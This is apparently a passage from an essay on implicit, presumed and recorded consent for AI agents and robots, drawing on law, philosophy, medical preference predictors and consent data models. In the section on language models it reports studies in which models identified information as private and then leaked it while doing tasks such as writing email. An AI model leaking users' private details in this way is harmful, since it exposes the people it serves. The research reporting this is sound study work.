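European and American courts disagree about whether silence online counts as consent. In 2013 the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had two checkboxes. One, for marketing by the company's sponsors, was empty, and the other, which allowed cookies to track entrants' browsing for advertising, was already ticked. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people who left the tick in place had not consented to the cookies, because an unchanged box doesn't show whether someone agreed, didn't read the text or never noticed the box. The preamble to the GDPR also rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

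An experiment from the same year supports the court's reasoning. Christine Utz and colleagues varied the cookie notices that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to cookies from other companies if each purpose had its own box and no box was ticked in advance. Some people who left the boxes empty may not have cared either way. But if hardly anyone ticks an empty box, it is hard to treat leaving a pre-ticked box alone as a choice to agree.

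American courts usually deal with the matter under contract law, where continued use can count as agreement. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the user was a software robot that Verio ran every day to collect sales leads from Register.com's database of website owners. Each answer came with terms that prohibited using the data for mass marketing, but Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. The court disagreed, comparing Verio to a visitor who takes an apple from a roadside stand and sees the sign giving the price only after biting into it. He has an excuse for the first apple, but he can't come back every day for another and claim each time that he saw the sign too late.

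Judges have limited this. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a man ordered two cheap tablet computers from a website with a link to its terms at the bottom of every page. Another federal appeals court held that he wasn't bound by the terms, because the site had neither drawn his attention to them nor asked him to do anything to accept them.

The apple case satisfies most of Simmons's conditions. Verio admitted knowing the terms, and it could have found sales leads elsewhere. Ordinary users seldom know the terms, and someone with ten years of photos on a service is closer to Hume's passenger than to a man choosing an apple. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine someone whose digital twin endorses products she would never recommend, apparently with her permission, because she once clicked through terms of service. A court might find that she had a contract with the company, but that wouldn't show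 that she had given the kind of consent that would keep the endorsements from wronging her.

For AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps, Knodel and colleagues recommend the European approach of keeping them off until the user turns them on. They add that designers need to consider the group's consent. If one person in a chat turns on an assistant that reads the conversation, it also reads her friends' messages. Her friends may not know it is there, so the company can't infer from their continued chatting whether they agree.

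### Why some acts need an explicit yes

People don't require explicit consent for everything, even though implicit signals are easy to misread, and Bolinger's argument about moral risk helps to explain why. When two people misunderstand each other, one of them bears the loss. If their community treats a behaviour as consent, the loss falls on the person who behaves that way by mistake; otherwise, it falls on whoever acted on the behaviour. A loose convention makes life easier for everyone but leads to more accidental consent, so it is fair only where its convenience is worth the risk to the people who may give the signal by accident.

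Bolinger thinks people can consent by accident to everyday favours much more easily than to operations or sex. Friends lend each other things all the time, so the convenience of treating a casual remark as permission to borrow a car is usually worth the risk of a mistake, and an owner who finds his car gone can take the bus. People seldom need to authorise an operation with a casual remark, and a mistake harms the patient far more than the surgeon. When a mistake would do serious harm, mostly to the person giving consent, the person receiving it has to look for a stronger signal if one is easily available. A man's friendliness and apparent flirting are weak evidence that he would agree to sex, and since his companion can ask him, she isn't entitled to rely on them.

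Reversibility matters because it lets the person giving consent correct a misunderstanding as it happens. A guest who sees the host pouring him wine he doesn't want can put his hand over the glass. Bolinger notes that most dealings that require consent take time and that people can revoke their consent along the way. Software often acts too quickly for this. An agent that takes "I suppose we're finished with these files" as permission to delete them may do so before the user can object. The designer can have the agent ask for explicit consent before deleting the files, or give the user time to object by keeping them for a month.

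Intimacy has more complicated effects. Ferzan (2026), a legal theorist, warns that people who write rules about consent each have a typical case in mind. Someone picturing two people who just met in a bar will want very different rules from someone picturing a couple married for ten years. Bolinger's account allows for this difference, since two people can develop signals that only they understand. Some couples agree in advance that "stop" won't mean stop and that another word will. But outsiders can't recognise such signals, and Bolinger thinks that if the law has to decide, it should assume there was no permission. Intimate acts also involve rights that people have especially strong reasons not to waive by accident. A care robot that washes a man every day may learn that he lifts his chin when he is ready for it to start on his face. It should still ask before washing a new part of his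 body, because he has never agreed on a signal for that.

Norms that differ between groups are another reason to ask. The larger and more mixed a community is, the fewer signals all its members know, so a product sold in fifty countries can rely on very few. Bolinger generally expects newcomers to learn the local signals or say that they don't know them, though she thinks minority groups with their own practices have some claim to accommodation. By her reasoning, a household robot is a newcomer in every home it enters, so it should do most of the learning, rather than the family.

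Asking has problems too, since people may say yes only because refusing is awkward, as the phone experiments suggest. A woman may find it easier to leave her study door shut than to tell a waiting robot "no". How confident a system must be before it acts without asking also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When the norm itself is unjust

Sweeney's wording lets a machine infer permission from norms without checking whether they are fair. For centuries, English law treated a wife as consenting to sex with her husband for as long as they were married, and the House of Lords abolished this rule only in 1991, in *R v R*. In 1950, a machine that inferred permission from English legal and social norms would have concluded that a wife who said no had consented.

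Bolinger's conditions give a better result. The rule that marrying signaled consent to sex was public, since most people knew it. But a woman could avoid giving the signal only by never marrying. That is far too great a burden for a rule nobody needed, since a husband could always ask. Marrying therefore never conveyed consent to sex, even though the law and most people treated it as consent.

The same reasoning applies where people treat a woman's "no" as an invitation to persuade her. In 1992 the legal scholars Douglas Husak and George Thomas argued that a man might be blameless for ignoring a refusal if enough women said no when they meant yes. They relied on a 1988 survey by Charlene Muehlenhard and Lisa Hollabaugh, in which 39% of 610 female students reported having done so at least once. That figure doesn't show how likely a particular "no" was to mean yes, because a woman who had done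 it once might have meant every other refusal. Muehlenhard also found later that many people had misunderstood the question. Bolinger's objection would hold even if the evidence were stronger. If "no" doesn't count as a refusal, a woman can avoid consenting only by resisting physically, which is difficult and dangerous, and no convention can fairly require that of her, however common the convention is.

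Bolinger accepts that a man who grew up with a bad convention may honestly believe he has permission, but she thinks he still wrongs the woman and owes her compensation. Otherwise some people's rights would be less secure than others' merely because their neighbours were more inclined to violate them. Requiring compensation also gives people a reason to abandon the convention. For the same reason, she thinks people should object when someone explains an assault by pointing to the victim's short skirt. If others accept the explanation, they help to establish the skirt as a signal of consent.

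A robot could learn less notorious conventions of this kind by watching people. Strangers often grab the handles of an occupied wheelchair and push, and many wheelchair users say nothing because they are tired of arguing or afraid of being tipped out. In thousands of hours of video, most of these incidents would look like accepted help. To catch such errors, a designer can check whether the people the system interprets as consenting mostly belong to one group, and what they would risk by objecting.

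### What language models know about norms

Language models are now very good at predicting what most people consider appropriate. In 2025 Pontus Strimling and colleagues had people rate the social appropriateness of 555 everyday scenarios and asked AI models to predict the average ratings. In their first study, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than every participant did. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so using one to check another would catch fewer errors than their scores suggest.

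A robot with that ability would know what holding a door open usually means, but it would still have to find out whether this woman knows the convention and whether she could have shut the door. An average rating can also hide disagreement. If half of a community thinks it is fine to walk into a neighbour's kitchen without knocking and the other half finds it outrageous, a model can predict the average rating perfectly and still be wrong about what each household thinks.

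Models have done worse when norms vary between countries. NormAd, a benchmark by Abhinav Rao and colleagues (final version 2025), contains about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Models judge whether the behaviour in each story is socially acceptable in that country. When the researchers supplied the relevant norm, the best models scored below 82%, while humans scored above 95%. When they gave only the country and a general value, the models fell below 60% and humans stayed above 90%. The models did better with English-speaking cultures than with those of the Global South. They also recognised acceptable behaviour more reliably than unacceptable behaviour, which is the more dangerous bias for a system that infers permission. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

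Other researchers test whether models share information appropriately, mostly using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity". The theory holds that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient who tells her doctor about her depression implicitly permits him to tell the specialist he refers her to, but not her landlord. These norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared.

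A model that knows such a norm may still not act on it. In 2024, Yijia Shao and colleagues found that models often correctly identified information as private when asked, then revealed it while carrying out a task, such as writing an email for a user. GPT-4 leaked private information in about 26% of cases even when instructed to be careful. In 2025, Microsoft researchers made models examine each flow of information before acting. On the same kind of task, this cut leaks from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1. At those rates, an agent that handles a family's email would still leak often.

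Assistants that remember their users can leak more about them. CIMemories, a test that Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published in late 2025, gives a model a series of tasks and more than 100 personal details about an invented user. Each detail is necessary for some tasks but inappropriate to share in others. The worst models revealed up to 69% of the details in tasks where they didn't belong. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Telling models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

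Disclosure becomes more likely when a prompt is repeated, which is especially worrying for implicit consent. Given the same prompt, a model might keep a user's depression from her landlord on Monday and mention it on Tuesday. She told the assistant about it on the understanding that it would always respect the difference between a landlord and a doctor, and a single failure is enough for the landlord to find out.

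## Acting for people who cannot be asked

Sweeney's main example of implicit permission is an unconscious person. A system may assume that the person wants to stay alive unless there is a written agreement to the contrary. But an unconscious person has done nothing that could convey permission, so the system is relying on presumed consent rather than implicit permission.

The example also conflicts with Sweeney's own requirement of "right mind" permission, which an unconscious person can't give. Read strictly, his definition implies that a stranger who restarts her heart violates her right to body integrity.

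### Why a rescuer doesn't need permission

Doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies without consent, and courts have often explained this by saying that the patient implicitly agreed. In the Canadian case *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle that he thought endangered the patient's life, and removed it while the man was still under anaesthetic. The judge ruled for the surgeon, reasoning that he had a duty to save the patient's life or health. The judge thought it better to rely on this duty than on fictional consent.

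People have to ask before touching someone so that she can control what happens to her body. If she is unconscious and will die without treatment, waiting for her answer doesn't give her any control, but treating her lets her make her own decisions later. The rescue is permissible without consent, just as it is permissible to take someone's mug without asking when a life depends on it.

The choice of explanation affects how much a rescuer may do. In another Canadian case, *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean found tumours in the wall of the womb and tied the woman's fallopian tubes to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. A rule based on presumed consent could have allowed this, since she might well have agreed if asked, but a rule based on necessity doesn't, because she could have decided after waking up. The court held the surgeon liable. Similarly, a robot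 that finds its owner collapsed may start chest compressions and unlock the door for paramedics, but it may not order a new boiler just because he would probably have approved.

Sweeney's calculator could justify the rescue without mentioning consent. It lists failing to help someone "right in front of you" to survive, when helping takes little sacrifice, among the most serious breaches. This breach has no exception for people who have refused treatment. The specification needs one, because otherwise a system could conclude that it must resuscitate a dying man who has signed a refusal.

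The assumption that people want to stay alive also becomes weaker once the emergency is over. It is a good reason to resuscitate a stranger in the street, but a poor reason to feed her through a tube for years. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a survey in which most patients with serious illnesses would not choose treatment if they would survive with severe physical or mental impairment.

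### What evidence to use, and in what order

When there is time to investigate, a decision-maker can start with the evidence closest to the person's own decision and turn to less direct evidence only when that runs out.

| Evidence | How to check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A valid earlier instruction | Confirm who wrote it, that she had capacity, that it covers this situation and that she hasn't withdrawn it | She never wrote one, or didn't foresee what has happened |
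| Her known wishes | Ask who heard them, when, and what she was talking about | Relatives misremember, or report their own wishes |
| What similar people want | Test the predictions on people who can still answer | She is unusual, or the data leave out people like her |
| Her interests | Compare her likely pain, abilities and length of life under each option | The people judging rely on their own values |

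An advance directive is an instruction a person writes for a time when they can't decide. In 1979 an Ontario doctor, David Shulman, treated Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash. She carried a signed card saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood transfusions. He gave her blood anyway, probably saving her life, and the courts awarded her $20,000 for battery. Her card was undated and unwitnessed. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, a refusal of life-saving treatment binds doctors only if it is in writing, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even if life is at risk. It is unclear whether Sweeney's exception would cover her card, since she had made no "agreement" with anyone.

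Formalities like these are useful because informal signs can mislead. In 2017, doctors in Florida described an unconscious man with "Do Not Resuscitate" and a signature tattooed on his chest. They first decided to treat him, since they could reverse that choice later, but ethics advisers told them to honour the tattoo, and the hospital then found a formal order that confirmed it. In 2012, other doctors described a patient who had "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest after losing a poker bet, but who did want resuscitation. A robot could read either tattoo, but the words alone would not show whether the patient wanted resuscitation.

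Most people never write a directive, and those who do often fail to cover the situation they end up in, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review. Others may also ignore or lose track of what a patient has said. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. A system that finds an order in the record should therefore check it against the patient's own statements.

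### An earlier instruction and a happy patient

Sometimes a directive is clear but the person seems to want something else now. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had met. She enjoyed her painting and her peanut butter sandwiches, and opened her mystery novel at a different place each day. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, while she still had capacity, had signed an instruction refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. She might, for example, catch pneumonia that antibiotics could easily cure.

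Dworkin thinks the doctors should let Margo die. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole go well. Margo could once judge what kind of ending would suit her life, but no longer can. He concludes that her earlier decision still holds, and that treating her out of kindness would violate her autonomy.

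The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that few people plan their lives as the coherent story Dworkin describes. People also write directives without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can no longer revise the document. Patients with capacity often change their minds when they become ill, and a rule that binds Margo to her old opinion denies her that chance. Dresser also doubts that the earlier Margo has authority over someone who may share few of her memories or concerns. She thinks doctors should give priority to the present patient, who can suffer or enjoy herself.

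In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with dementia still value things, such as helping others, even if they can no longer work out how to act on those values. On her view, Dworkin's reason for ignoring their present wishes doesn't apply to them, though it may apply to someone who only enjoys sensations.

In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia who had asked for euthanasia in a written directive. The directive left it partly to her to say when the time had come, and she had since given conflicting answers. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee, and when she stood up during the procedure, her family held her down. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled the next year that doctors may act on such written requests.

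Margo's directive is easier to follow than the Dutch woman's because Margo doesn't resist anything. She has no view about antibiotics now, so her earlier decision may be the only one she ever made about them. When someone struggles, following her directive means using force on a frightened person who can't understand why. A care robot should therefore never use force to carry out an old instruction. In less serious cases, it can often let the person have what she wants now. For example, if a lifelong vegetarian with dementia reaches for a ham sandwich, the robot might offer her something else first, but it shouldn't pull the sandwich away.

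### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

Some people want others to use force on them later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. Psychiatrists call similar agreements self-binding directives or Ulysses contracts. While well, a woman with bipolar disorder might write that her doctors should admit her to hospital at the first signs of mania, even if she refuses.

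Tania Gergel and colleagues reported in 2021 on a British survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder about their views of such directives. Of these, 82% supported the idea, mostly because they knew their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents volunteered for the online survey, so they may not represent everyone with the condition.

These agreements avoid one of Dresser's objections. Someone who has had several episodes of mania knows what they are like. After each one she can look back, as Margo will never be able to, and decide whether she is glad that her doctors overruled her. If she isn't, she can cancel the agreement.

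It is hard to decide when the agreement applies. If the woman still has capacity when she refuses, overruling her puts an old decision above a valid new one. If doctors wait until she has clearly lost capacity, she may already have spent her savings, which is what she wanted to prevent. The agreement can address this by naming early signs, such as three nights without sleep, but these can have other causes, such as a crying baby.

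Software could enforce such agreements strictly. After recovering, Ruth, the woman with depression who wanted to give away her flat, might tell her agent never to transfer her property while she is ill. If the agent decides when she is ill, it can refuse any order by calling it a symptom. She would be safer with a condition that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, such as a two-week delay on any transfer, or confirmation from a friend she has named. She also needs a way to cancel the agreement while well, or she will have given the agent permanent control over her property.

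### How well relatives predict

If there is no directive, doctors usually turn to the family. The ethical standard is "substituted judgment", meaning that relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well they do this. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses to people who could still decide and asked which treatments they would want. They then asked a relative, or someone the person had chosen to decide for them, to guess the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the guesses were right 68% of the time.

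Relatives predicted a patient's wishes no more accurately when the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed those wishes with them, although doctors and lawyers commonly recommend both. So if a robot's owner can't speak, the robot shouldn't treat her daughter's statement that "Mum would want this" as conclusive, even if the daughter is sincere and her mother appointed her.

Some relatives say what they think is best for the patient instead of trying to predict what the patient would choose. Relias Media's *Study* reports research in which surrogates gave more weight to their own view of the patient's interests than to the patient's preferences. They may be good judges of those interests, but a system would be wrong to record their answer as the patient's wish.

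Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life wishes, in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. If 30% of answers change, even a perfect copy of someone's earlier answers would match only 70% of her later ones. Relatives, at 68%, may therefore be closer to the best achievable accuracy than they appear.

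### Predicting from similar people

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using statistics alongside relatives' guesses about what a patient would want. Their Patient Preference Predictor would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and record traits that correlate with their answers. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, gender, education, marital status and religion among these traits. For an incapacitated patient, the predictor would estimate what people with similar traits usually want.

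Critics object that this relies on the wrong kind of evidence. A woman's age and postcode may correlate with refusing a ventilator, but they aren't her reasons for refusing one. The delivery company had a similar problem when it inferred permission from the colour of a customer's front door. The predictor is also least reliable for people whose views differ from their group's, and these people may care most about having their views respected.

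### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes to answer this objection with a language model trained on material from the patient herself. It describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

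The predictor's builders would collect S's emails, blog and social media posts, and records of past treatment decisions. If she had prepared while she was well, they could add her answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses, or her choices in a game that made her trade one outcome against another. They could also use her relatives' answers. They would then train an existing language model further on this material, a process called fine-tuning, so that its output becomes more like what S would write. They could give medical material more weight by training on it more times.

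The model would predict which treatment S would want and how she would want others to decide, including how far to involve her family. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how strongly she would feel. Her relatives and doctors could consult these predictions, but whoever had legal authority would still decide. Ideally, people would choose in advance whether to have a predictor, what data it could use and how much weight its predictions should get against their relatives' views.

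Nobody has yet formally tested the full proposal. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues say they are still working on a prototype. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, now describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns what matters to a patient by taking her through different scenarios. This approach relies less on her old emails and more on asking her while she can answer.

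Researchers have tested several simpler predictors. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It compared three models, built from demographic data, data that a medical record would probably contain, and fuller information about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* and *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two options and asked it to predict others. The patients were synthetic, with choices that the researchers generated from real patients' answers.

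| Who or what predicted | Evidence used | Predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives and chosen surrogates (Shalowitz and colleagues) | Knowing the patient | Treatment choices | 68% |
| Statistical models (Starke and colleagues) | Survey data | Wanting resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, 50 synthetic cancer patients | 28 earlier choices | 20 more choices | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, 605 synthetic kidney patients | 5 earlier choices | 1 more choice | 80.0% |

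None of these models used a patient's own writings. The rows also involve different questions, so the kidney result doesn't show that GPT-4 would do better than relatives at the same task. Accuracy can also be high just because most people give the same answer. If 70% of people want resuscitation, a program that always predicts "yes" is right 70% of the time without using any information about the patient.

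Earp and colleagues are more hopeful because of another study, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an AI simulation of each person. The simulations matched about 69% of people's survey answers. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers, so the simulations did about 85% as well as the people themselves. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most relatives manage, but the simulations' 69% accuracy on the survey is close to the relatives' 68%. This comparison is rough because many of the survey questions had more than two possible answers, which made them harder.

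Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the predictor is unnecessary if S left relevant statements and unhelpful if she didn't. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read the message itself. They need to see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, which fine-tuning would hide. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's text and presents the result in her style. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds S's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with the date and source. Her family and doctors would then interpret them.

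The search tool seems better where S said something direct. The dilemma is less convincing where the evidence is spread over many choices. None of the kidney patients' five earlier choices stated the answer to the sixth, but together they helped GPT-4 predict it. A predictor could use such patterns where a search would find nothing to quote, but S's family couldn't easily check whether the prediction came from her data or other people's. With either tool, the data may represent some patients badly. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients.

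### A correct prediction is still not permission

Even if the predictor is right that S would refuse the feeding tube if she could, she hasn't refused it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act accordingly. More data can help only with the factual question. Dworkin similarly thought that a hypothetical contract was "no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of contract.

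The predictor's designers may want it to recommend what fits a patient's deeper values rather than predict what she would say. Earp and colleagues discuss a patient who would have refused an injection out of a morbid fear of needles. They think the predictor should recommend the injection anyway, because it fits her deeper values. The injection may well be good for her. But if Renzo is right that a refusal made on a whim still counts, that is a reason to treat her despite the answer she would have given, and recording the recommendation as her consent would be misleading.

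Earp and colleagues reply that the predictor should be compared with current practice. S can't decide, and somebody has to. Her husband may know what she wanted without understanding why, and few people would think he disrespected her by reporting it. Choosing what she would probably have chosen at least takes her values into account, and does so better than a guess or a hospital's routine. This is a good argument for using a reliable predictor when asking is impossible, but not for using one on a patient who is asleep and will wake in an hour.

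S could also have authorised the predictor herself by signing a document that let her doctors rely on it. That would have been real permission, though for a way of deciding rather than for a particular treatment. Some people would probably sign. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their families after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. But that research doesn't show that the other patients would choose an AI system. A person who signs also needs to know how often the predictor is wrong.

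A specification can distinguish these cases by recording the reason for acting. "S refused this in writing", "she authorised the predictor" and "the predictor estimated 70%" should be separate entries, so that a doctor who later finds an old letter from S knows whether the letter overrides a decision she made or only an estimate.

### Organ donation by default

Some countries apply presumed consent to whole populations. Since 2020, English law has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have opted out, which it calls "deemed consent". Under Simmons's conditions, a person's silence isn't consent if they have never heard of the rule.

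The philosopher Michael Gill defended opt-out organ donation in 2004 without claiming that silence is consent. If most people want to donate, he argued, taking organs from those who haven't objected will go against fewer people's wishes than not taking them. He treats taking organs from someone who didn't want to donate as just as bad as failing to take them from someone who did. Critics reply that the first mistake is worse because only it interferes with the person's body.

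Opt-out laws may also matter less than their supporters hope. In 2019 Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 17 countries that had them with 18 that didn't, and found no significant difference in rates of donation after death. In England, specialist nurses still talk to the family before any donation, and relatives who object can usually stop it in practice.

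## Writing consent down so that software can check it

Before a robot can check whether it has someone's permission, a designer has to decide what a record of permission contains. Most software has relied on privacy notices, a practice known as "notice and choice". In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) complained that AI researchers used the idea of consent without a way to represent or reason about it. He collected nine criteria from the philosophy and law of consent.

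Singh sorts the criteria for consent by three standards that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied to anything people tell each other. The objective criteria concern the public act of giving permission, the subjective ones concern the giver's state of mind, and the practical ones concern the law and the relationship between the two parties.

| Group | Criterion | What it requires | In Sweeney's definitions? |
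|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | Others can observe the consent | No, norms alone can supply it |
| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces the giver | Only threats of force count |
| Subjective | Truth | The giver's beliefs are true and complete | No |
| Subjective | Capacity | The giver is mentally fit | Yes |
| Subjective | Cognition | The giver believes and intends that she is consenting | No |
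| Subjective | Attention | The giver uses her mental faculties | No |
| Practical | Statutes | The giver meets legal criteria, such as age | No |
| Practical | Power | The receiver does not subjugate the giver | No |
| Practical | Honesty | The receiver does not mislead the giver | Partly, if someone withholds information on purpose |

The row on statutes shows a gap in Sweeney's wording, which would let a healthy, rational ten-year-old who knows the facts validly permit a robot to sell his bicycle. Singh also separates truth from honesty, which helps with the case of the old man and his listening device. The old man lacks a relevant fact in all four versions, but the company is dishonest only when it lies or deliberately keeps quiet.

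The nine criteria would rule out too much, though, if they were strict requirements. Nobody has complete beliefs about an operation, and the attention criterion could void careless consent, which most participants in Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's first two studies accepted as valid. Singh offers the list as a starting point for research. A program can at least check some of the practical criteria, such as the giver's age or whether the receiver is her employer, before it asks her anything.

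### A permission as a record

Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, turned consent into a data structure with five parts:

⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩

They mention someone lending a car to a friend who is moving house, on condition that he doesn't park it outside his old home. The following version adds invented details to show how the parts fit together. Nadia lends Tom her car for a weekend, and software in the car decides whether to unlock it for him.

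| Part | Meaning | Nadia's car |
|---|---|---|
| G | Consent-giver | Nadia |
| R | Consent-receiver | Tom |
| N | The norms they have agreed on | An authorisation, a commitment and a parking ban |
| g | The receiver's stated goal | Tom's belongings are in his new flat |
| t | The action that needs consent | Driving the car |

The action is itself a pair ⟨p, r⟩, where p is its effect (someone has driven the car) and r is the resource it uses (the car). The authorisation adds a condition c:

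AU = ⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩, with c = c_start ∧ ¬c_expiry

Tom may drive once the start condition is true and as long as the expiry condition is false. If Nadia lends him the car from 6 pm on Friday to 6 pm on Sunday, c is true only between those times. In the commitment, CO = ⟨R, G, p, g⟩, Tom promises to move his belongings if he drives the car. People who offer permission unasked may need no commitment in return. For example, someone whose Facebook account has been hacked might tell the company that it can delete the account.

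The record is always in one of seven states.

| State | When it applies | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | Nadia and Tom are discussing terms | No |
| Deferred | They can't agree | Yes |
| Active | They have agreed | No |
| Unrealised | The permission expires before Tom drives | Yes |
| Renegotiate | One of them withdraws | Yes |
| Honoured | They have kept every norm, and Tom has moved his belongings | Yes |
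| Violated | Someone has broken at least one norm | Yes |

Before acting, an agent looks up who owns the resource. If the agent owns it or already has authorisation, it can go ahead. Otherwise it states a goal and negotiates, and if the negotiation succeeds, the system adds the new norms to those already in force. A monitor then updates the state as events occur.

Apeiron and colleagues' main example is Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which allegedly stored biometric data from users' photos without their consent. In the model, a user authorises Facebook to scan a photo to suggest a tag, but nobody has lifted the separate ban on storing biometric data, so storing it would be a violation. The model handles such cases well because storing data and scanning a photo are different actions. It has more trouble when the action stays the same and something else changes.

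### A trip to the beach and an early return

Apeiron and colleagues hold that a permission belongs to one agent, action, goal and set of norms, so a new purpose needs new consent, but their algorithm doesn't enforce this. Suppose Nadia lets Tom drive her car to move his boxes by Sunday, and on Saturday he decides to drive it to the beach. When he tries to unlock the car, the software finds Nadia's authorisation for driving and doesn't compare the goals. If he still moves all his boxes by Sunday, he has kept every norm and the record ends as Honoured.

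Nadia could prevent this by adding a ban on other uses, which the model allows. Or a designer could make the software check the goal along with the action. The car can't detect why Tom is driving, but it can detect that he is heading for the coast, much as the judges in *Jardines* inferred the detectives' purpose from what they did. Tom could also lie about his purpose from the start. The model allows for this with a function that chooses which goal an agent states, since it may differ from the real one.

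Suppose he skips the beach. At noon on Saturday, after he has made the first of three trips with boxes, Nadia writes that she needs the car back. Her message should move the record to Renegotiate and cancel the authorisation. In the published example of withdrawal, a user changes her mind before Facebook scans the photo. Withdrawing halfway through causes two problems.

One problem is that the model counts a commitment as broken whenever the receiver has acted and the goal isn't yet met. After one trip, Tom has driven the car but hasn't moved everything. The monitor checks for violations before withdrawals, so it marks the record as Violated, with Tom at fault, even though he had no time to finish the job. A deadline in the commitment would fix this.

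The other problem is that once the authorisation is withdrawn, Tom may not drive the car at all, even to return it. The agreement therefore needs a second, narrow permission that stays in force after withdrawal and covers stopping safely. Likewise, a patient who tells a lifting robot to stop when he is halfway out of bed still needs it to put him down.

Anyone who programs the model should also list its parts in the same order throughout. The definition puts the giver first, but the algorithms put the receiver first. Software that mixed the two orders could record Nadia's loan of her car to Tom as a loan from Tom to Nadia.

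### What the record leaves out

The record becomes Active as soon as both sides agree, whatever made them agree. The five parts would be the same if Tom had threatened to publish Nadia's private photographs, hidden that he had lost his licence, or asked her when she was very drunk. Apeiron and colleagues claim that their model helps to identify insincere consent and deception, but it can detect a deceiver only if he breaks an agreed norm. If Tom gets the car by blackmail and then returns it clean and on time, the record ends as Honoured.

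A designer therefore has to add fields for the conditions of valid consent.

| Missing from the model | What to record |
|---|---|
| Coercion | What the receiver said would follow a refusal, and any known threat from someone else |
| Information | What the receiver told the giver, and which facts he knew mattered to her |
| Capacity | Which abilities someone checked, for which decision and at what time |
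| Type of permission | Explicit, implicit or presumed, with the words, conduct or norm behind it |

Each of the first three fields should allow "unknown" as well as "met" and "not met", and should record who made the judgement. Otherwise software will probably treat an empty field as "met", as the published model in effect does.

The model also needs an eighth state, perhaps called Void. Withdrawal ends a permission only from that moment on, so Tom's first trip with the boxes remains permitted. But if Nadia agreed because of blackmail, that first trip wronged her too, and he may owe her compensation for it. She might reveal the threat only weeks later, so the software must be able to change a record from Honoured to Void, even though Honoured is supposed to be final.

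### Scope, duration and passing permission on

The scope of a permission includes the acts, purposes, people and period that it covers. Acts are hard to define because one act can require others. Tom can't drive the car without opening the door, moving the seat and using petrol, but the published check tests only whether the particular action was authorised. The designer must either list all these acts or write a rule that a permission includes any act that the main act requires. That rule would cover using the petrol but not using the contents of the glovebox.

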